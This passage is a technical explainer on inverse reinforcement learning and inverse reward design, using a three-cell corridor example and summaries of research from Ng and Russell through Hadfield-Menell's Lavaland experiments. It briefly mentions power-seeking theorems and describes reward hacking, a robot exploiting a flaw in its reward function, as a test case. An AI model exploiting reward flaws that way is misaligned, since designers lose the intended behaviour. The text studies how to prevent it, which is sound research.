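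Turner and colleagues also define a dominated pattern of visits as one that no reward function makes strictly better than every alternative. Alternating between two states when the agent could stay in either, as the shuttling corridor agent does, is dominated because staying in the better one is always at least as good.

The power-seeking theorems concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. In one of the paper's examples, seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. "Most" refers to a count of reward functions, which matches the actual probability only if nothing is known about how the reward was chosen. Designers usually try to specify a good reward, and a uniform distribution over rewards has biases of its own.

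### Sets of policies that no reward singles out

Some preferences are visible in behaviour but can't be written as a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always find such a reward for the behaviour they want. The designer may specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind of task, the researchers found cases that no such reward can express.

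The paper's central example has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that assign a different action to each state. A reward that makes both of them optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that assign the same action to both states are also optimal. No reward can make the right choice in one state depend on what the agent does in the other. For the same reason, no reward in a grid world can express "always move in the same direction" without specifying the direction.

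The same limitation appears in the corridor. Suppose an agent always stays in B, and is willing either to stay in both A and C or to leave both, but never to stay in one and leave the other. Any reward that makes both of its policies optimal also makes it optimal to stay in B and in only one of A and C. An observer who sees the agent follow each policy at different times, and fits a reward to them, will conclude that it is indifferent between staying and leaving in A, and also in C. The fitted reward omits the agent's rule of making the same choice in both states.

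If policies must be optimal from every cell, a reward determines which actions are optimal in each cell, and every combination of those actions is an optimal policy. The corridor has 3 × 7 × 3 = 63 possible ways to assign optimal actions to cells, while its twelve policies form 4,095 non-empty sets. Only about 1.5% of these sets can therefore be the full set of optimal policies for some reward on state-action pairs. With state-only rewards, just 11 sets can be: the five single policies with a positive volume, five sets of tied policies on the borders between them, and the set of all twelve.

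Abel and colleagues ran experiments on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether a reward could express each of 200 random sets of policies per setting. They used a linear program that compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single state. The program finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise proves that none does. In nearly every setting, rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another.

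Judging policies only by their value from a starting state adds a less interesting kind of counterexample. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, no reward can make one better than the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) uses a framework in which policies that lead to the same distribution of outcomes are interchangeable, so it allows no preference between these two. The example with linked choices is harder to dismiss, because the agent's behaviour differs. Richer descriptions of goals can help with some cases of this kind. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a ranking of policies that reward machines (reward rules with a small memory of what has happened so far) can produce but ordinary rewards can't.

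## Choosing one reward function from the set

An observer often needs a single reward function to train a robot or describe what an agent wants. Since the observed policy is optimal under every function in the feasible set, any rule for choosing among them adds an assumption. In the corridor, this assumption often determines whether the chosen function ranks A above B, because the agent's behaviour is consistent with either ranking.

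### The widest margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell look for the reward function that maximises the gap between the value of the observed action and that of the next-best action, summed over all states. Larger rewards would make this sum arbitrarily large, so they cap the size of each reward. They also subtract λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours simple reward functions. Linear programming can solve the resulting optimisation problem.

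In the corridor, the next-best action is to stay in A, to stay in B and to go left in C. The three gaps, without their common factor γ, are 0.1b + 0.9c − a, c − b and c − b again. With rewards capped at 1, the program maximises

2.9c − 1.9b − a − λ(|a| + |b| + |c|)

We can treat each reward separately. Raising c from 0 to 1 adds 2.9 − λ to the objective, lowering b to −1 adds 1.9 − λ, and lowering a to −1 adds 1 − λ. Each change is worthwhile only if the amount it adds is positive. The resulting reward functions all make the observed policy optimal.

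| λ | Rewards in A, B, C | What the agent appears to dislike |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | −1, −1, 1 | A and B |
| 1 to 1.9 | 0, −1, 1 | B |
| 1.9 to 2.9 | 0, 0, 1 | nothing |
| above 2.9 | 0, 0, 0 | nothing (it doesn't like anything either) |

One policy gives three accounts of what the agent dislikes. Adding 1 to each reward in the first gives (0, 0, 2), so in both the first and third accounts, A and B are equally good and C is better. The second account puts A halfway between B and C because two of the three alternatives involve extra time in B and only one involves extra time in A. That difference comes from the corridor's layout and isn't evidence of the agent's preferences.

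According to Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the paper, the program returns only zeros when λ is above a certain threshold, and the best choice is just below it. In the corridor, this choice gives (0, 0, 1). The advice suits agents that care about few states, because the penalty tends to set most rewards to zero. In Ng and Russell's grid world, for example, only one cell had a reward, and The Gradient reports that the estimated reward function became simpler as λ rose.

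*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) applies a program of this kind to a larger grid, 16 by 16, and recovers rewards from an optimal policy in 1.65 seconds, with λ = 2 and a cap of 100. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated rewards score about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered rewards matched the true policy's action in 94% of cells. However, reward functions with a high similarity can still rank states differently. In the corridor, (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) have a similarity of 0.8 but rank A and B in opposite orders.

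The result also depends on how the margin is defined. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) adds up the gaps to all the alternatives instead of using only the gap to the next-best one. In the corridor, this changes the objective to 4.8c − 2.8b − 2a before any penalty, which gives the same three accounts at different values of λ. Komanduru and Honorio use a support vector machine, a method for separating two groups of points. It requires every gap to be at least 1 and then minimizes the total size of the rewards. The answer for the corridor is (−0.1, 0, 1), so A now ranks below B. With (0, 0, 1), leaving A beats staying by only 0.9, and a slightly negative reward for A makes up the difference with the smallest increase in total size.

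Komanduru and Honorio compared their method with Ng and Russell's on problems with five states and five actions, and with seven of each, using transition probabilities estimated from samples. With enough samples, their rewards made the observed policy optimal in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's often did not. This is probably because Ng and Russell's program maximises the sum of the gaps, which can leave some gaps at zero, where a small error in the estimates is enough to make another action look better.

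### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that performs as well as the expert's, whether or not they found the right reward function. Policies with nearly the same expected feature counts have nearly the same value under any feature weights of limited size. Their algorithm therefore looks for a policy whose counts match the expert's:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature counts.
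2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, with the squares of the weights adding up to at most 1.
3. Stop if this margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert to within the tolerance, whatever the expert's true weights are. The user can inspect the list and choose one, or mix the policies at random so that the average counts match the expert's.

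Suppose each cell of the corridor is a feature and the agent starts in A. The expert's counts are (1, 0.9, 8.1). If the first policy stays in A, its counts are (10, 0, 0), and the best weights point along the difference, (−9, 0.9, 8.1). Scaled to the allowed size, they are (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). The observed policy is optimal for these weights, so the algorithm has matched the expert after one round. Other first policies lead to other weights:

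| What the first policy does from A | Number of policies | Weights on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| stays in A | 6 | −0.74, 0.07, 0.67 |
| moves to B and stays, or shuttles between B and C | 3 | 0, −0.71, 0.71 |
| shuttles between A and B | 2 | −0.43, −0.39, 0.82 |
| walks to C and stays (observed) | 1 | none, since the counts already match |

The arbitrary first policy determines whether A ranks above or below B. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward function, because their guarantee depends only on matching the counts.

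Their main experiment measured the same thing. They divided a 128 by 128 grid into 64 square blocks and made each block a feature with a 10% chance of having a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time. They compared the algorithm above with a simpler version that replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a geometric projection. Over 40 runs, both approached the expert's counts at a similar speed, with the simpler version slightly ahead.

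The guarantee also depends on having the right features. Abbeel and Ng prove that if the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state, so the bound is weak when the errors are large. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) tests the margin version on grids with five random features. The method had large losses when the learner knew the features only imprecisely, even though the test favoured it by counting the best policy from the first 100 rounds.

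### Maximum entropy

Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature counts. In 2008, Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas and two co-authors proposed choosing the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond those counts. When moves always succeed, this distribution gives each path a probability proportional to exp(total reward along the path).

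The observer then looks for the weights that make the observed paths most likely. The weights start at zero. Each update subtracts the counts expected under the current weights from the observed counts, usually multiplies the difference by a small step size, and adds the result to the weights. At the best weights, the two sets of counts are equal.

The corridor is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the agent starts in A and makes two moves. It can follow five paths, and with all weights at zero, each has a probability of 20%. On average, a path includes A 1.8 times, B once and C 0.2 times, counting the start. The observed path, A to B to C, includes each cell once. With a step size of 1, the first update changes the weights for A, B and C to (−0.8, 0, 0.8), which raises the probability of the observed path to 51%. The second update changes them to (−1.10, −0.18, 1.29), which raises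 the probability to 69%.

The weights never converge. This is because the agent follows the observed path every time, but the model gives the other paths some probability as long as the weights are finite. In practice, the observer has to stop the fitting at some point or penalise large weights, which is a further assumption.

This rule also ranks A and B for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the same agent starts in B, it can follow seven paths, and the first update gives (−0.57, −0.86, 1.43), so B now has the lowest weight. The updates begin by comparing the agent with a random walker, which tends to stay near the start, so an agent that leaves quickly appears to dislike its starting state.

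The method works better on noisy behaviour, where finite weights can match the counts. Ziebart and co-authors applied it to drivers' GPS records on a road network with hundreds of thousands of states. They used about 20 features to infer route preferences and predict where drivers were heading.

### Bayesian averaging

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian IRL in 2007. The observer assigns each reward function a probability before seeing any actions (the prior), then multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward function. Normalising the products gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, so the probability of the observed actions depends on the optimal action values.

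Computing the posterior exactly is usually impractical, but a random walk through the reward functions can draw samples from it. The walk starts from any reward function. Each step changes one reward slightly at random and recomputes the optimal action values. If the product of prior and likelihood increases, the walk keeps the change. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. After many steps, the fraction of visits to each region of reward functions approximately matches that region's posterior probability, and the average of the visited functions estimates the posterior mean.

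A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the posterior's mean reward function. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward function therefore has the smallest expected loss.

For an exactly optimal agent, the posterior is the prior restricted to the feasible set. Suppose the prior is uniform, with each cell's reward between −1 and 1. As the calculation for the goal-directedness score showed, the observed policy has probability 19/60, of which 10/60 comes from rewards that rank B above A. The probability that the agent prefers B to A is therefore 10/19, or about 53%.

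Across the feasible reward functions, the rewards for A and B differ by about 0.48 on average, with A higher in some and B higher in others. These differences nearly cancel out in the mean reward function, (−0.29, −0.24, 0.5), which puts B just 0.05 above A and so suggests that the agent hardly cares which of the two it is in.

Choosing the most probable reward function is no better. Under a uniform prior, all feasible functions are equally probable, and under a bell-curve prior centred on zero, the most probable ones are at or near zero. If the observer allows for mistakes but sees the agent make none, each repetition shifts probability towards reward functions under which mistakes would lose more reward. The posterior moves towards the edge of the allowed range, close to (−1, −1, 1), which is also what Ng and Russell's program returns for a small λ.

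### Best case, worst case and average

The choice of reward function matters when someone uses the function to plan in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they handle this choice. Suppose a wall now separates B from C, and a robot that starts in A has to act on the agent's behalf.

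A *best-case* method picks one feasible reward function and plans as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli put maximum entropy IRL in this group. They treat margin maximisation as a similar heuristic, justified mainly when the aim is to imitate the agent. A robot that picks the rewards (0, −1, 1) would stay in A, and one that picks (−0.1, 0, 1) would move to B, and either action is ideal if the robot has picked the true rewards.

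A *worst-case* method picks the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest. With rewards between −1 and 1, a robot that stays in A could lose 18, because the true rewards might be (−1, 1, 1). One that moves to B and stays there could lose 16.2, under (0.8, −1, 1). A robot that shuttles between A and B forever can lose at most 8.5, the smallest maximum loss of any policy. No agent with a preference between A and B would follow this policy to satisfy its own preferences. The method needs limits on the rewards, since otherwise the possible loss can be infinite for every policy. It is also computationally hard in general.

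An *average-case* method, such as Bayesian IRL, minimises the average loss over the feasible set. With the uniform prior, it sends the robot to B. The expected gain over staying in A is only 0.45, because the mean reward function gives the two cells nearly equal rewards.

### The bias of the uniform prior

Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging but object to the uniform prior. They prove that, although this prior treats all reward functions in the range alike, it can make some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen anything.

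Their proof for rewards on state-action pairs uses an environment with two states. In the first, the agent can stay or move to the second. In the second, both available actions keep it there. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would give each a probability of 1/4. But a very patient agent stays in the first state only if the reward for staying there is higher than both rewards in the second, which happens a third of the time. The two policies that stay therefore have a probability of 1/6 each, and the two that move have 1/3 each.

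A similar proof covers state-only rewards. The corridor is an even more extreme example for these rewards, because seven of its twelve policies have probability zero.

To remove the bias, Lazzati and Metelli limit the values and penalties instead of the rewards. If each value V(s) and each penalty ζ(s, a) in the formula for the feasible set can vary within a fixed range, the volume of the resulting set of rewards is proportional to |det(I − γP)|, where P is the policy's transition matrix. This determinant is 0.1 for the observed corridor policy and 0.001 for the policy that stays put in every cell, so the first would be a hundred times as probable as the second. Lazzati and Metelli make all deterministic policies equally probable by allowing a wider range of values for policies with a small determinant. The range for each of the three values is about 4.6 times as wide for the policy that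 stays put, which offsets the hundredfold difference because 4.6³ is about 100.

It is debatable whether a prior should make all policies equally probable. An observer who expects agents to care about where they are has good reason to be surprised by one that moves back and forth between states forever. With state-only rewards, no smooth prior could make all policies equally probable, because some are optimal only when rewards tie exactly. A prior designed with this aim also depends on the environment, so an observer who met the same agent in two environments would start with a different prior in each. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a prior that is neutral in one environment can be biased in another.

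One reply to the worry about using different priors is that the method doesn't assume the agent's rewards came from the prior, but uses it as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy that is neither too optimistic nor too cautious. This is a reasonable defence of the method for planning, but it means the resulting average is weak evidence about what the agent wants.

### The average explanation

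With the new prior, the average of the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli call its centroid, has a simple formula. The values range equally far above and below zero, so they average to zero and the whole V part of the reward disappears. What remains is the average penalty, which is zero for observed actions and the same negative number for all the others. Adding a constant and changing the scale gives

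r(s, a) = 1 for the action the agent takes in s, and 0 for every other action

In the corridor, going right in A, going right in B and staying in C each have a reward of 1, and the other four actions have 0. A reward function of this kind made the shuttling policy optimal in an earlier section.

The average reward function therefore rewards the agent for following the observed policy. Under this function, the policy has a value of 10 from every cell, so the agent has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Many individual functions in the set do favour some cells over others, but these preferences cancel out in the average.

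The formula follows from treating positive and negative values alike and giving every penalty the same range, not from the correction for bias. Lazzati and Metelli also calculate the average when policies have unequal weights, and the result is the same in every state the agent visits. An observer who knows the complete policy has only one policy to average over, so the weights of the others don't matter.

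The results are similar for noisy agents. If a soft-optimal agent visits every state, the average reward for an action is log π(a | s), which is also the reward an observer gets by setting V = 0. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the formula is the same except that π(a | s) is first divided by the probability of the agent's most frequent action in that state.

In states that an optimal agent never visits, each action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. A robot in such a state then has a reason to move to states the agent does visit, where it can earn 1 per step by copying the agent.

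### Replaying the actions elsewhere

Lazzati and Metelli simulated these average rewards on 10-by-10 grids with five actions (four arrows and a stop). One expert, with γ = 0.7, went right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid the arrows were reversed, so "left" moved the agent right, and in some simulations certain cells were off limits. Lazzati and Metelli planned in this grid with the average reward, using discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95, and compared the resulting policy with one designed to take the same actions in the same cells about as often as the expert did.

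The two policies were quite similar, since both tried to replay the expert's actions. The main difference was that the average reward treats all visited cells equally, while the imitating policy gives more weight to cells where the expert spent more time. The results were much the same for a second expert, which acted randomly. These simulations illustrate what the method does, but they don't test whether the expert would have wanted the outcome.

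Replaying the agent's actions can fail badly in the corridor. Suppose every cell has all three actions, and moves into a wall leave the agent in place. If the effects of "left" and "right" are then swapped, a robot that knows the agent's complete policy still gets a reward of 1 for choosing "right" in A and B, so it moves from B to A and pushes against the wall forever. If the agent wanted to be in C, the robot should have chosen "left".

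A robot that had only seen the agent stay in C would do better. It would get a reward of 1 for staying in C and 1/3 for any action in A or B, so from B it would go to C and stay there. Knowing more of the policy makes the result worse here, because each observed action adds a reward for repeating it, even when the action no longer has the same effect.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the robot knows the complete policy, copying it is optimal under the average reward in *any* new environment with the same states and actions and no extra constraints. The reward function then gives the robot nothing useful beyond the policy, although Russell argued for inferring rewards on the grounds that they transfer better than policies. Lazzati and Metelli note that Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine had earlier shown that the reward log π(a | s) can cause errors in new environments. Fu, Luo and Levine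 responded by adding assumptions that shrink the feasible set.

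## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

Even when a designer writes a robot's reward function by hand, the true one may still have to be inferred. Designers usually settle on their numbers by checking that they lead to good behaviour in the situations they have thought of, and many other numbers would have passed the same check. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore treat the written reward function, which they call the proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants. They ask which true reward functions would have led the designer to write this proxy for the training environment, meaning the one the designer had in mind.

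In inverse reinforcement learning the observer sees behaviour, whereas in inverse reward design (IRD) the observer sees a reward function and computes the behaviour it would produce in the training environment. After that the two problems are nearly the same, because both methods learn about the true reward only through behaviour in one environment, and both leave the same ambiguity. For example, a designer who wants a robot to walk to C and stay there could write the proxy reward (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0, 1) or (0, 0.5, 1) for the three cells of the corridor. All three proxies produce the same walk, so they are the same evidence, and a robot that receives (0.5, 0, 1) should not conclude that the designer likes A better than B. IRD has the practical advantage that the proxy gives the robot a complete policy for the training environment without a demonstration.

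### The observation model

Let w\* be the designer's true feature weights and M the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(proxy | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in M)

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, except that the designer chooses among reward functions instead of actions, and β sets the designer's precision. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

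P(w\* | proxy, M) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β w\* · φ) / Z(w\*)

Here φ lists the expected feature counts of the behaviour the proxy produces. Z(w\*) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

The corridor shows why Z matters. Suppose the robot starts in A and follows its proxy optimally, and the designer could have written any rewards between −1 and 1. As the calculation for the goal-directedness score implies, 19/60 of these proxies make the robot walk to C, 20/60 make it settle in B, and 21/60 keep it in A. With β = 1, the chance that the designer writes a proxy that leads to C depends on the true rewards as follows:

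| True rewards in A, B, C | Return from walking to C | Return from settling in B | Return from staying in A | Chance of a proxy that leads to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 97% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 8.55 | 4.5 | 0 | 98% |
| 1, 0, 1 | 9.1 | 1 | 10 | 27% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 32% |

Without Z, the constant reward (5, 5, 5) would seem by far the best explanation, because it gives the walk to C a return of 50. Dividing by Z corrects for this, since a designer with constant rewards gains nothing by choosing one proxy over another and would write one that leads to C only by chance. The rewards (1, 0, 1) lie outside the feasible set, but they keep some probability because the designer's mistake would reduce the return by only 0.9. As β grows, that probability shrinks to zero.

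Z has only three distinct terms in this example, but in a larger environment the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy and repeat the sum for every candidate w\*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample plus the candidate w\* itself. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which turns the problem into maximum entropy IRL. The robot computes what it would do under the proxy in the training environment, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them.

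The model treats the designer's errors as random, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers also make systematic errors. They add that the inference can't work well unless the prior gives some probability to a good approximation of the true reward. For example, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would approximate the true reward well.

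### A corridor with lava

Suppose the designer tests the robot only in the ordinary corridor, but the robot will later encounter lava. Each step in C is worth 1, each step on ordinary floor is worth 0, and each step on lava is worth an unknown amount ℓ. The training corridor has no lava, so no proxy can make the robot touch it there. The feature count for lava is therefore zero in every term of the formula, and ℓ drops out. If the prior treats ℓ as independent of the other weights, the posterior for ℓ is the same as its prior.

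In the new environment, B is covered in lava, and a detour leads from A to C through two cells of ordinary floor. Let the prior for ℓ be uniform between −20 and 20.

| Plan from A | Return | Average over the prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| through the lava to C | 8.1 + 0.9ℓ | 8.1 | −9.9 |
| around the lava to C | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| onto the lava to stay | 9ℓ | 0 | −180 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally gives lava a reward of 0 and walks through it. A robot that runs IRD and then maximises the expected reward does the same, because the average of ℓ is also 0. Only a risk-averse planner, which here picks the plan with the best worst case, takes the detour. IRD identifies which weights the planner should be cautious about.

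The same caution makes the robot miss good surprises. If the unfamiliar cell were worth 20 per step, the robot could earn 180 by staying there, but because it plans for the worst case, it would still walk around the cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this limitation, using a giant pot of gold as their example, and expect that robots will need to ask the designer further questions.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Subtracting ℓ from the reward of every cell doesn't change which plan is best for any particular ℓ, since it only adds a constant. But it makes lava worth 0 whatever ℓ is, while ordinary floor is worth −ℓ and C is worth 1 − ℓ. The worst cases become −173.9 for walking through the lava, −192.7 for the detour and −20 for staying on the lava, so the planner goes to the lava and stays there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the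 robot's starting state, the average features of its training behaviour, and a measure of how much reward the environment offers overall. The training average worked best in their tests. They also found it more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole trajectory, because a limited sample of reward functions may not include one that assigns a low reward to every terrain at once.

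*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares a planner of this kind, which uses the worst of 100 sampled reward functions, with one that subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the reward in each state. In the corridor, the variance of ℓ is about 133, so the second planner would also take the detour unless the penalty were very small. Neither rule follows from the designer's proxy, so someone also has to specify a preference for how much return the robot should give up for safety.

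### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid world with a target and three kinds of terrain. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The true reward favoured reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava.

Two versions gave the robot convenient features. In the version about side effects, each terrain, including lava, had its own indicator, as in the corridor example. The other version was about reward hacking, in which a robot exploits a flaw in its reward function. It used two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training. On the test maps, one sensor gave the same reading for lava as for grass, and the other gave the same reading for lava as for the target. Reward functions that rely on either sensor fit the training behaviour equally well, so the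 cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified as a target.

Two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The simulated designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

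Robots that used IRD and risk-averse planning entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. Results with the fitted linear reward were similar to those with convenient features, but all methods did much worse with the classifier. The classifier has to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and mislabelling a single cell as the target is enough to attract the robot.

These results show that the method can avoid a danger that the designer forgot, even without a feature for it. They provide less evidence about whether the robot is useful, because the researchers measured only the share of runs that touched lava, and a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planner after comparing several on the two versions with convenient features, so the results for those versions are somewhat optimistic.

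### Getting more evidence from the designer

A proxy reward written for one environment leaves much of the true reward uncertain. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment. The robot multiplies the proxies' likelihoods to get a single posterior over the true reward, then maximises expected reward under that posterior. The designer therefore doesn't have to find one reward function that works in every environment, which is difficult because correcting the behaviour in one often spoils it in another.

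The researchers tested this on 30 people designing rewards for grid worlds and 60 designing rewards for a robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. On average, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time than writing a joint one. It also reduced regret (the return lost compared with the best plan) by 69.8% in new environments. The separate proxies still did better when the researchers applied IRD to the joint proxy as well, so the improvement did not come only from treating rewards as evidence. But participants saw the desired trajectory and only had to reproduce it, whereas real designers often have to work out what they want.

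In follow-up studies, Ratner and colleagues varied the size of each environment's feasible set. People needed less time when the set was large, because many rewards produced the right behaviour. Regret was lower when the set was small, because fewer wrong rewards could produce that behaviour. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and made little difference when each contained two or all five.

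Multiplying likelihoods is justified only if the model of the designer is right. If the model is wrong, two proxies can contradict each other, and the product of their likelihoods may assign high probability to a reward function that neither supports. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) propose a method for two conflicting reward functions that uses a broader distribution, which makes the robot more cautious but less informed.

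In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) keep the same training environment and ask the designer to choose from a small set of proxies. This can reveal preferences between suboptimal plans, which the designer's favourite proxy doesn't show. In the corridor, the robot could offer (1, 0, 0), which keeps it in A, and (0, 1, 0), which sends it to B to stay. The first plan has a true return of 10a and the second a + 9b, so a perfect designer prefers the first exactly when a is greater than b. The answer to this one question therefore ranks A and B, which the optimal walk to C doesn't. If the true rewards are (0.5, 0, 1), a designer with β = 1 answers correctly 99% of the time.

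The robot chooses questions by how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and navigating a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. Even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions, and actively chosen sets did better still. Large sets gave more information at first, but small ones were better for resolving the remaining uncertainty.

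They also let the designer adjust a few weights while the robot fixed the others. This worked even when the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features and the designer could write only linear proxies. When the robot wrongly assumed the true reward was linear too, it became confident but still had high regret. A narrow posterior is therefore not evidence that the robot has the right set of candidate rewards. Questions about the training environment can't reveal the value of lava, because every proxy they compare leads to a lava-free plan.

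A designer who has left out a feature needs to see a different environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose the designer's next environment, again by estimating how much it would learn. They tested this in a driving simulator with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised their rewards over four rounds. The resulting rewards caused fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards designed for random or crowded environments. Crowding was a poor predictor of where a proxy would fail, and one crash happened on a nearly empty road with two other cars. If the designer adds a feature in response to a proposed environment, the robot has to reinterpret all the earlier proxies with that feature included.

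He and Dragan assume the robot can draw on a large collection of possible environments. In the corridor example, the robot can ask about lava only if some environment in the collection contains it.

### Misjudging the designer's options

The robot can compute the sum Z correctly only if it knows which proxies the designer considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when an observer is wrong about a person's options. In their example, a shopper who buys expensive peanuts may not have noticed the cheap ones, and an observer who overlooks this will infer that the shopper prefers high prices. The paper includes proxy rewards among the kinds of feedback with this risk, because the robot sees what the designer wrote but has to guess what else the designer could have written.

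Suppose the true rewards in the corridor are (0, 0.5, 1), but the designer's software offers no way to reward C. The available proxies either keep the robot in A or make it settle in B, and the designer chooses one that leads to B. What the robot learns depends on the options it assumes:

| Behaviours the robot thinks the designer could have chosen | What it infers | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| staying in A, settling in B | B is better than A | yes |
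| staying in A, settling in B, walking to C | B is better than A and than C | only about A |
| settling in B, walking to C | B is better than C | no |

In the last row, the designer's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers, so everything the robot learns from it is false. Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal, using demonstrations instead of proxies. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options. When the best option was unavailable to the person but the robot's assumed set included everything the person could choose, mean regret was 0.228. When the two sets only overlapped, mean regret rose to 2.059, but it was about zero if the person did have the best option.

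The median regret was zero in every group, so most errors about the options did no harm, but a few did a great deal, with regret as high as 24.7. The researchers suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. However, they drew most of the option sets at random, and real people's blind spots are not random. In one other test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. That excluded a route that avoided lava altogether, and the robot formed badly wrong beliefs about the reward.

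A designer can also be wrong about the environment. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. If the designer confuses the two switches, any reward that looks right to the designer will send the agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no true reward that suits both the environment the designer imagines and the real one, and that this rules out IRD in such cases.

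The example works because the agent can't act in the end states, so it gets rewards only for pressing switches. If the designer could instead reward being in the safe state, the same reward would work with either arrangement of the switches. The argument is therefore strongest against rewards on state-action pairs, and it gives designers a reason to reward outcomes where they can.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also report that IRD violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations on average, across five kinds of grid world in four sizes each. This is weak evidence against the original method, because their version skipped the posterior. It gave a high reward to every state that all optimal plans visited in the designer's model and a negative reward to every state that none visited, then maximised the result without risk aversion. Their own method avoided violations by querying which states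 mattered, and needed between 1.4 and 14.25 queries on average.

### Fixed proxies and later corrections

A more general objection concerns how much any reward function written in advance can tell a capable agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on the information that a proxy must carry about the true reward if an agent that maximises it is to perform acceptably:

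information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D measures how far acceptable performance lies above what an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward. If acceptable performance is 0.5, performance under an unrelated reward is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy must carry about 2.3 million bits.

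If the robot reinterprets the proxy with IRD and then maximises the posterior mean, the bound still applies, because the mean contains no information from the designer beyond what was in the proxy. The theorem doesn't cover worst-case planners, which don't maximise a single reward function. It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about the others. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal rewards. Features generalise much further, since a single weight for lava applies to every outcome involving lava, but only if the designer or the robot has the right features.

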